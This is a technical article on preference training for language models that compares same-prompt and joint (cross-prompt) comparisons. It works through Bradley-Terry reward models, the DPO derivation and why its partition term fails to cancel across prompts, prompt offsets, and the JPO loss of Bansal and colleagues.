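# Training language models on joint comparisons and on same-prompt preferences

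## What same-prompt and joint comparisons are, and how models are trained on them

In preference training, a language model learns from judgements about which of two outputs is better. This stage usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness, tone, or whatever separates a good summary from an adequate one. The model's input is called the prompt, and its output is called the answer. Nearly all preference training uses same-prompt comparisons, in which a judge (a person or another AI model) sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better answer. A smaller body of work studies joint comparisons, in which the judge sees two prompts, each with its own answer, and picks the better prompt-and-answer pair.

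In a same-prompt comparison, a labeller reads a prompt and two responses to it, then picks the better response. For example, the labeller could compare two models' summaries of a Reddit post printed in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which a man asks for tips for his first ever date, at the beach. One summary mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. The other adds that this is his first date, that the couple will cycle there, and that he is nervous.

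In a joint comparison, the labeller might see the beach post with only the first of those summaries, next to a different post with its own summary. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' data include a post about someone who showed a friend a picture of a pet tarantula and had the phone smashed. The two summaries are about different subjects, so there is little point in asking which is the better text. The labeller has to decide whether the first is a better summary of the beach post than the second is of the tarantula post.

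Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected joint comparisons in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. Annotators saw two instructions with one response each and chose which response was better for its own instruction, or called the two equally good or bad. The form listed the same questions to consider (is the response helpful, natural, accurate?) as the form for same-prompt comparisons, which Bansal and colleagues call conditional preferences.

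### The reference model, the reward and the win rate

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has mostly learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, and the model learns to answer what the user asked.

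Preference training then starts from the fine-tuned model. A frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, serves as a point of comparison. The reference model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives it with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. Developers infer it from the comparisons because no one observes it directly.

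Researchers mostly measure whether the training worked by the model's win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a fixed comparison answer. Stiennon and colleagues used the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts as the comparison answers. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to these 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning. Part of that advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their score by about 5%. Win rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because a win rate depends on the judge and on the comparison answers.

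### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, under which the probability of preferring item $i$ to item $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\exp(r_i)+\exp(r_j)} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both does not change it.

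The model comes from contests between players, and it is not obvious what a "player" is when the data are judgements of text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, treat each prompt-and-answer pair as one and spell out what the model then takes for granted. Every answer has a true, fixed utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and picks whichever answer looks better to them. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. On this reading all the randomness in the labels comes from who happens to do the judging. (If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model of 1927.)

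Preference data also differs from sport in that a given prompt-and-answer pair typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between the outputs of competing models. At the time of the count they cite, it had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In preference data, $N$ pairs give only $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each pair would take at least on the order of $N \log N$. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that computes a score from the prompt and the answer, so that what it learns from one comparison carries over to new pairs. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number.

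Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. This is the negative log-probability of the judges' choices under Bradley-Terry. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 higher than the rejected one, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss. A tie adds 0.69, and a lead of 2 for the wrong answer adds 2.13.

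Both rewards in the formula have the same prompt $x$ because that is how people collect the data. Lambert's table of reward-model types, in the September 2026 edition of his book, still describes the standard kind as trained on completions to the same prompt. But as Sun and colleagues point out, one can also put $r_\phi(x_1,y_1) - r_\phi(x_2,y_2)$ inside the logistic function and train on joint comparisons with no other change. The two kinds of data constrain the reward differently, because same-prompt comparisons give no information about a prompt offset $c(x)$, an amount added to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$.

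### Maximising reward without leaving the reference model

A reward model only scores answers, and the language model still has to change. The classic recipe is reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to solve

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

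The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the trained model writes. An answer that is ten times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model contributes a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single style of answer. They say it also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are more reliable.

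This problem has an exact solution, and the rest of the section depends on it. The derivation here follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Fix one prompt $x$. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Now define

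$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} \exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

The partition term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all answers to $x$ add up to one. With these definitions, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL divergence has to be minimised. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$.

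The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. If the reference model gives each a probability of one half and $\beta = 1$, then $Z = 0.5 \times 2.718 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.859$, and the good answer has probability $1.359/1.859$, or about 73%.

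With real text, the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every answer the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. For years, this made the exact solution more of theoretical interest than of practical use for training.

### How DPO removes the partition term

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run the solution backwards. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

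$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward of an answer is thus the change in its log-probability, scaled by $\beta$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. For two answers to the same prompt that difference is

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log Z(x),$$

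and the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Put this difference inside the logistic function, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and take the negative log-probability of the judges' choices as before. With $\Delta_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability, the result is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

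$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w) - \Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with $\beta\Delta_\theta$ in place of the reward. It requires neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The more confidently the model ranks the two in the wrong order, the larger the step. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

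GPT-4 preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's, with each method at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With the prompt used for the main results, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 67% of these DPO–PPO judgements, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (65%). The models were small by later standards, with at most 6 billion parameters, but the method spread, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still derives it from the same closed-form solution.

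### Where the cancellation fails

Everything above turns on $y_w$ and $y_l$ being answers to one prompt. Take a joint comparison of $(x_1,y_1)$ with $(x_2,y_2)$ and the same substitution gives

$$r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x_2)} + \beta\big[\log Z(x_1)-\log Z(x_2)\big].$$

The final bracket is zero only if the two prompts have equal partition terms, and there is no general reason to expect that.

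We can see the size of the error by adding a second prompt to the toy example. On the first prompt, the reference model still gives the good answer half the time, and $Z = 1.859$. The second prompt has the same two rewards, but the reference model gives the good answer only 10% of the time. Its partition term is $0.1 \times 2.718 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.172$, and the best model gives the good answer a probability of about 23%. The two good answers have the same reward, so under Bradley-Terry a judge should prefer each one half the time. But the log-ratio is 0.38 for the first ($\log(0.731/0.5)$) and 0.84 for the second. A DPO-style loss that leaves out the bracket would turn these into a 39% chance that the judge prefers the first. It overrates the second answer only because the reference model rarely wrote it. Training on this loss would therefore push the model away from the correct solution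 to fit the judgements.

The example also shows that $Z(x)$ is high for prompts that the reference model already handles well, because it is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's own answers. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) also observe in *Relative Preference Optimization* that once a method contrasts answers across prompts, differences between partition terms are informative but hard to estimate. Reward models trained on joint comparisons don't need to estimate these differences, because they represent the reward directly as a number rather than through the language model's probabilities.

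### The main positions, and two meanings of "joint"

The standard approach is to compare answers only within a prompt, and the original form of DPO depends on this. Bansal and colleagues instead ask judges for joint comparisons and train the language model on them, and Sun and colleagues argue that comparisons across prompts suit reward models as well. Yin and colleagues' Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) builds derived cross-prompt pairs from existing labels, matching a preferred answer to one prompt with a rejected answer to another, so it needs no new judgements. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a related method, trains on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. Another option is to keep the single prompt and condition on more context, especially who the user is. Sun and colleagues' account of Bradley-Terry includes a bias term for each annotator, which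 the standard model treats as noise and a personalised model could try to learn.

The word "joint" can describe either the judgements collected or the probability optimised, which makes these positions somewhat harder to compare. A judgement is joint when someone compares two prompt-and-answer pairs with different prompts. As for the probability, DPO uses that of an answer given its prompt, $p(y \mid x)$, while Bansal and colleagues' method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), uses the joint probability of prompt and answer, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$.

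Their experiments on summaries and dialogue use both joint judgements and a joint loss. Their further test on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of general instructions, uses a joint loss but no joint judgements. They took UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 same-prompt comparisons, paired preferred answers to some prompts with rejected answers to others, and assumed that the preferred answers would win. A reward model of the kind Sun and colleagues describe can instead be trained on comparisons across prompts, with a loss that doesn't include the probability of a prompt. The AlpacaEval2 result is therefore weak evidence that joint judgements provide information that same-prompt judgements don't, and a good reward model trained across prompts would not be evidence that $p(x,y)$ is the right quantity for a language model to optimise.

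## The case for comparing only answers to the same prompt

A joint comparison can show that the answers to one prompt tend to be better than the answers to another, but a language model cannot use this information because it has to answer whatever prompt the user gives it. Supporters of same-prompt comparisons can therefore argue that every judgement should go towards ranking answers the model could give to the same prompt.

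### Why the prompt offset drops out

Take any reward $r(x,y)$ and add a prompt offset to get $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. The function $c$ can be anything, say 5 for one prompt and −200 for the next. For two answers to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x) = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so each same-prompt judgement has the same probability under $r$ and $r'$, and no amount of same-prompt data can distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

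The best language model does not change either. Putting $r'$ into the exact solution from the previous section gives

$$\frac{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{e^{c(x)/\beta}\,\sum_{y'}\exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} = \pi^*(y\mid x),$$

because the factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in every term and cancels. The training objective leads to the same result more directly. Adding $c(x)$ changes the average reward by the average of $c$ over the prompts, and the model has no influence on that amount. This second argument also covers a model too small to reach $\pi^*$, since the offset adds the same constant to the score of every possible model.

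Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt, and conclude that training needs to recover just one reward from each set of equivalent rewards. DPO uses the one whose partition term equals 1 for every prompt, so the offset comes from a formula rather than from the judgements. Rafailov and colleagues also note that earlier reinforcement learning systems shifted rewards to average zero to reduce variance, so the developers of those systems were deliberately discarding the offset.

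Statisticians know the general version of this result. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that, for a fixed set of items, the model determines the rewards only up to one added constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds the condition that chains of comparisons must connect all the items. Same-prompt data never meets that condition when there are several prompts, because no comparison links answers to different prompts. A same-prompt dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore leaves 10,000 unknown constants, while joint comparisons that link all the prompts would leave one.

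### An example with two prompts

Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose prompts A and B each have two possible answers, to which the reference model gives equal probability. The rewards are 3 and 2 for the answers to prompt A, and 0 and −1 for the answers to prompt B.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability under the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | better | 3 | 20.09 | 0.731 |
| A | worse | 2 | 7.39 | 0.269 |
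| B | better | 0 | 1.00 | 0.731 |
| B | worse | −1 | 0.37 | 0.269 |

Each answer's probability is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all answers to the same prompt. Adding 3 to both rewards for prompt B would make them equal to those for prompt A without changing the probabilities.

Joint comparisons would show the difference between the prompts. A judge would prefer A's better answer to B's better answer 95% of the time, and would prefer even A's worse answer to B's better one 88% of the time. Perhaps A asks for a capital city and B asks for a proof that the model can barely start. The gap reflects a real difference in what the model can do, but the model cannot answer a request for the proof with the capital city. The best it can do on B is still to give the better answer 73.1% of the time.

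### The cost of indirect evidence

Joint comparisons can also reveal which of A's answers is better, by comparing each of them with an answer to B. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the rewards of A's two answers and $b$ for the reward of the answer to B. Then

$$a_1 - a_2 = (a_1 - b) - (a_2 - b).$$

Each difference on the right has to come from noisy judgements. If the errors are independent, their variances add. Suppose one judgement gives an estimate with variance $v$, whichever two answers it compares. Using $n$ judgements for the direct comparison gives a variance of $v/n$. Splitting them equally between the two indirect comparisons gives $2v/n$ for each, and $4v/n$ for the difference. The indirect method therefore needs four times as many judgements to reach the same precision.

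A large offset increases the number of judgements needed, because judgements with a near-certain outcome carry little information. Under Bradley-Terry, the estimate of a reward difference from $n$ judgements has a variance of roughly $1/(n\,p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of preferring the first item. Comparing A's answers directly, with $p = 0.731$, gives about $5.1/n$. Comparing each of them with B's better answer instead, with $p = 0.953$ and $p = 0.881$, gives about $63/n$, or twelve times as much. An answer to B with a reward of 2.5, halfway between A's two, would reduce the ratio to about 3.3, but the developer would already have to know the offset to pick such an answer on purpose. These ratios apply when each reward has to be estimated separately. They don't carry over directly to a reward model, which pools evidence across many prompts.

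In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and compared its scores with reference labels supplied with the data. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. If a joint comparison used one answer to each of two randomly drawn prompts, about three quarters of the variance in the difference between GPT-5's scores would therefore come from the prompts.

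Best-of-N, which samples several answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, can use only the remaining quarter. GPT-5's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest out of four achieved 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare pairs of answers to the same prompt side by side. On 7,000 pairs, these comparisons captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, against 21.1% for the separate scores. Much of the gain came from breaking ties, since the separate scores were equal for about 60% of pairs and GPT-5 called only about 4% of the side-by-side comparisons a tie. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the overall figures. Landesberg also reports that the gains did not always hold in stricter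 tests with four answers. The experiment supports comparing answers side by side over scoring them separately, but it included no joint comparisons.

The three-quarters figure also depends on the dataset. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variance in human ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. In its successor, HelpSteer2, the share was close to zero. The two datasets differ in their raters, their rating procedure and the source of their answers, so the cause of the drop is unclear. If judges making joint comparisons behaved like HelpSteer2's raters, the offset would make up very little of the signal.

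### Keeping topic and difficulty fixed

A shared prompt also makes the judge's question clearer. Both answers are for the same task, so the judge doesn't have to weigh a decent attempt at a hard proof against a flawless answer to an easy question. In a joint comparison, one judge might give credit for attempting the hard proof, while another considers only how well each answer succeeded. Both approaches are reasonable, but a reward model trained on a mixture of them would learn an offset between prompts that partly reflects who judged which pair.

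Reward models' scores can also be hard to compare across prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 answers to each of 10 prompts. The relationship between an answer's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt, so the same score could mean an excellent answer to one prompt and an ordinary answer to another. Ten prompts are a small sample, and a model's scores are weak evidence of how well people would compare answers across prompts.

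### Limited data and shared parameters

The invariance proof assumes that the reward is already correct apart from the offset, but developers have to estimate the reward from limited data, with one network for all prompts. Learning how prompts compare might help the network rank answers within each prompt, even though the ideal model does not need the offset.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives a reason to expect joint comparisons to help. Changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning will probably leave the same answers helpful, so judgements about one version should carry over to the other. If the reward varies smoothly across prompts, joint comparisons might help a model learn how it varies. The paper also acknowledges that the reward may change abruptly from one prompt to the next, in which case little would carry over. A reward model trained on same-prompt data also shares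 its parameters across prompts, so joint data has an advantage only if comparing prompts teaches the network something it would not otherwise learn.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran experiments that come close to testing this, although they used ratings instead of joint comparisons. Their reward models learned to predict the rating of each answer. Let $e_j$ be the model's error on answer $j$ and $\bar e$ its average error over the $n$ answers to a prompt. The squared error then splits into two parts:

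$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + \bar e^2.$$

The first part measures errors in the differences between answers to the prompt, and the second measures the error in the prompt's average level. One version of the model trained on both parts, another trained on only the first, and a third used average ratings that the researchers had shuffled between prompts.

Among 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, the version with the correct averages ranked 68.1% of same-prompt pairs correctly, compared with 66.4% for the shuffled version and 65.0% for the version with no averages. With groups of four answers from HelpSteer, the version with no averages did better, at 76.1% against 75.3% for the one with the correct averages. Retraining the same kind of model changed the order of 15% to 19% of pairs, so small differences in accuracy are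 hard to interpret. The two experiments give no clear sign that learning the offset helps a model rank answers to the same prompt.

The solution $\pi^*$ is also not necessarily ideal. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, DPO and similar losses cannot improve a model on prompts where it is weak without making it worse on prompts where it was already optimal. For example, suppose people prefer one answer 73.1% of the time, a good model should match that proportion, and the reference model already does. DPO with $\beta = 1$ would still multiply the odds by 2.72, raising the answer's probability to 88%. The penalty pulls the model towards the reference model equally strongly on every prompt, whether or not the reference model needed correcting. This weakens any argument that assumes $\pi^*$ is the best possible model,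 but it does not support joint comparisons, since Hu and colleagues' remedy is a different loss that still trains on same-prompt pairs.

### When same-prompt comparisons have little to offer

Two answers from the same model are often close in quality. If their rewards differ by 0.1, a judge prefers the better one 52.5% of the time, and distinguishing that from a coin toss with 95% confidence would take around 1,500 judgements. Landesberg found that when GPT-5 had scored two answers equally, its side-by-side choices agreed with the reference labels 66.3% of the time if the labels were close and 94.1% of the time if they were far apart.

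In the HelpSteer data that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, all four answers had the same rating for 57 of the 378 prompts, so those ratings provide no same-prompt preferences. A joint comparison could still separate a prompt where every answer was excellent from one where every answer was poor.

A defender of same-prompt data would reply that the model can't learn what a better answer would look like just from the fact that all four are poor. If the developer has the budget for new answers and judgements, it could sample more varied answers, perhaps from several models, and compare those. This reply is weaker if good answers share features across prompts, and poor answers do too, because a reward model could learn what is wrong with the poor answers by contrasting them with good answers to other questions.

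Some prompts have only one answer. Chat logs, for example, usually record a single reply to each message, and the user is no longer available to judge a second. Same-prompt training can't use this data unless someone collects another answer and a new judgement. Joint comparisons can use the existing answers, although someone still has to judge the pairs. KTO can also use them, and it needs only a label for each answer.

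### Uses that need the offset

Best-of-N and the training of a language model need only differences between answers to the same prompt. Several other uses of a reward model depend on the offset:

- declining to answer, or passing a question to a person, when the best available answer scores below a threshold;
- filtering a training set by keeping the highest-scoring answers across many prompts;
- ranking outputs from different prompts, for instance to send the worst ones to a human reviewer;
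- finding the topics on which a model performs badly.

In the earlier example, a system with a threshold of 1 would give both of A's answers and withhold both of B's. If B's rewards were 3 higher, it would give all four. Same-prompt data fits both sets of rewards equally well, so the developer cannot use it to determine which behaviour is right.

In practice, reward models trained on same-prompt comparisons seem to learn a useful offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the top 30% of HelpSteer answers across all 378 prompts. The selected answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for answers selected at random and 3.73 for answers selected by the ratings themselves. They then removed the offset by generating other answers to each prompt and subtracting the average score of those answers from each original answer's score. This left every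 within-prompt ranking unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models.

Three of those six models had trained on pairwise preferences, and their results dropped by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points. Their training loss did not constrain the offset, but the offsets they learned still contained information about quality. The most likely reason is that the network computes all its scores from shared features, so a feature that marks a good answer to one prompt also raises the scores of answers to other prompts. One of the three, the Tulu 3 reward model, had no documented training on HelpSteer or HelpSteer2, so its drop of 0.15 points is hard to attribute to having seen the data.

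Training on the offset directly worked better. In the experiment with groups of four answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned the correct averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than the model trained without them, even though it was slightly worse at ranking answers within a prompt. Among the models trained on pairs, the corresponding advantage over one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss was 0.18 points. In a preliminary test, however, language models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the offset showed no detectable difference.

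Score thresholds were less dependable. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept between 26% and 35% of those in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept between 46% and 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase could be legitimate, since more answers should pass the threshold in a dataset with better answers. But a developer who assumed that a threshold set on one dataset would keep the same share of answers in another would have been badly wrong.

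None of these uses requires joint comparisons, because ratings of single answers also fix the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski learned it from average ratings, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that adding labels for individual responses to preference pairs can fix the absolute level of the reward. For questions with a checkable answer, developers can train what Lambert calls an outcome reward model on answers labelled correct or incorrect. It predicts the probability that an answer is correct, so a threshold on its output has a clear meaning. The case for using joint comparisons to fix the offset therefore depends on whether they do so more cheaply or more reliably than ratings.

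## The case for joint comparisons and the JPO objective

Bansal and colleagues first circulated their case for joint comparisons in 2024 and published it in the 2025 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They argue from everyday judgements and do not defend joint comparisons as a way to measure the prompt offset. Someone reading reviews on a shopping site will prefer an accurate, detailed review of a camera to a vague, incoherent review of a film, even though a film is no substitute for a camera. If people make such judgements all the time, a dataset of same-prompt comparisons leaves out some of what they prefer.

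The main example uses lists. In the same-prompt version, the instruction asks for four fruits other than apple. The annotator prefers orange, blueberry, kiwi and banana to apple, orange, banana and grape, because the first list leaves out apple. In the joint version, the annotator compares answers to two different instructions. One asks for four fruits, and the answer is apple, orange, banana and grape. The other asks for beach activities, and the answer is to wear sunscreen and not litter. The annotator prefers the fruit list because the other answer lists no activities. This shows that a joint judgement can make sense, but a same-prompt comparison could have exposed the same fault by pairing the sunscreen answer with one that suggested swimming and volleyball.

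The argument is more convincing for two answers that both lost their own same-prompt comparisons. Same-prompt data labels both as rejected, though one may be nearly right and the other useless. A joint comparison can rank them. Ratings of single answers can too, but Bansal and colleagues object that two answers with the same low score would still tie, and that ratings and rankings of the same answers can disagree. A finer rating scale would address the ties but not the disagreement.

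### More pairs from the same answers

Bansal and colleagues also argue that existing data can yield many more joint comparisons than same-prompt comparisons. With $n$ prompts and one answer to each, there are $n(n-1)/2$ joint comparisons and no same-prompt comparisons. Their summarisation data has about 11,800 prompts, which allows about 69.6 million joint comparisons with one answer per prompt, but only about 11,800 same-prompt comparisons with two.

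Judging the pairs still costs money. Bansal and colleagues paid about $100 for roughly 50,000 judgements from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and $720 for human judgements of 2,000 comparisons. At those rates, judging all 69.6 million pairs would cost about $139,000 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and $25 million with people.

Most of those judgements would also be redundant. The 11,800 prompt-and-answer pairs have 11,800 rewards, so 11,799 differences are enough to place them all on one scale, and any further comparison only reduces the noise. None of the comparisons adds a new answer, so the best answer to each prompt in the data stays the same. In the JPO experiments, going from 4,000 to 9,000 joint comparisons changed the win rate by no more than 1%, and the JPO paper leaves the problem of choosing the most informative pairs to future work.

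Needing only one answer per prompt may matter more in practice. Bansal and colleagues give the example of Kalamang, an endangered language for which collecting several answers to each prompt would be hard. Joint comparisons still need judges who can read Kalamang, but reading two existing answers takes less work than writing a new one.

Some prompts are too different for their answers to be compared sensibly. Bansal and colleagues imagine a judge comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. The judge might favour the helpful answer over the harmful one, or the reverse, regardless of how well each answer responds to its own prompt. They suggest using a measure of similarity between prompts to decide which pairs to compare. That would make the judgements clearer, but it would leave fewer usable pairs and could leave groups of prompts with no comparisons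 between them.

### Building the joint dataset

Bansal and colleagues used Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data. After removing repeated prompts, they had about 11,800 summarization prompts and about 12,800 dialogue prompts, each with two answers.

They built the two kinds of comparison as follows:

1. For the same-prompt data, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two answers to each prompt.
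2. For the joint data, they drew one of the two answers to each prompt at random and set the other aside.
3. They matched each drawn answer, together with its prompt, with the drawn answer to another prompt. This gave as many joint comparisons as there were prompts.
4. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged which answer was better for its own prompt.

Bansal and colleagues gave the judge every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If its choice changed with the order, they recorded a tie, and they excluded ties from the training data. This left 7,200 same-prompt and 7,700 joint comparisons for the summaries, and 9,400 same-prompt and 8,500 joint comparisons for the dialogues.

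The joint data contains only one answer per prompt, so it has no comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, even indirect ones through a third answer. A model trained on the joint data alone can therefore learn to rank answers to the same prompt only by generalizing from other prompts.

### The JPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to each word (more exactly, each token, a word or part of one) given the text before it. It can do this for the prompt as well as for the answer. Multiplying these probabilities over the prompt gives $p_\theta(x)$, and continuing through the answer gives the joint probability

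$$p_\theta(x,y) = p_\theta(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Write $(x_w,y_w)$ for the preferred prompt-and-answer pair and $(x_l,y_l)$ for the rejected one. The JPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w,y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w,y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l,y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\right)\right].$$

Bansal and colleagues omit the minus sign from this formula but describe it as a quantity to minimise. Minimising it as printed would train the model to favour the rejected pairs. Their version of the DPO loss has the same slip, but it is clear from their text that they mean to raise the probability of the preferred pairs.

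Each joint log-ratio splits into a part for the answer and a part for the prompt. The answer's part is $\Delta_\theta(x,y)$, the change in the answer's log-probability that already appears in DPO. Let $\Gamma_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the corresponding change for the prompt. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(x_w,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x_l,y_l)\big] + \beta\big[\Gamma_\theta(x_w)-\Gamma_\theta(x_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

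If the two prompts are the same, $\Gamma_\theta(x_w)$ equals $\Gamma_\theta(x_l)$, so the second bracket is zero and the JPO loss reduces to the DPO loss. The same formula therefore works for both same-prompt and joint comparisons, and Bansal and colleagues trained on a mixture of the two in their main experiments.

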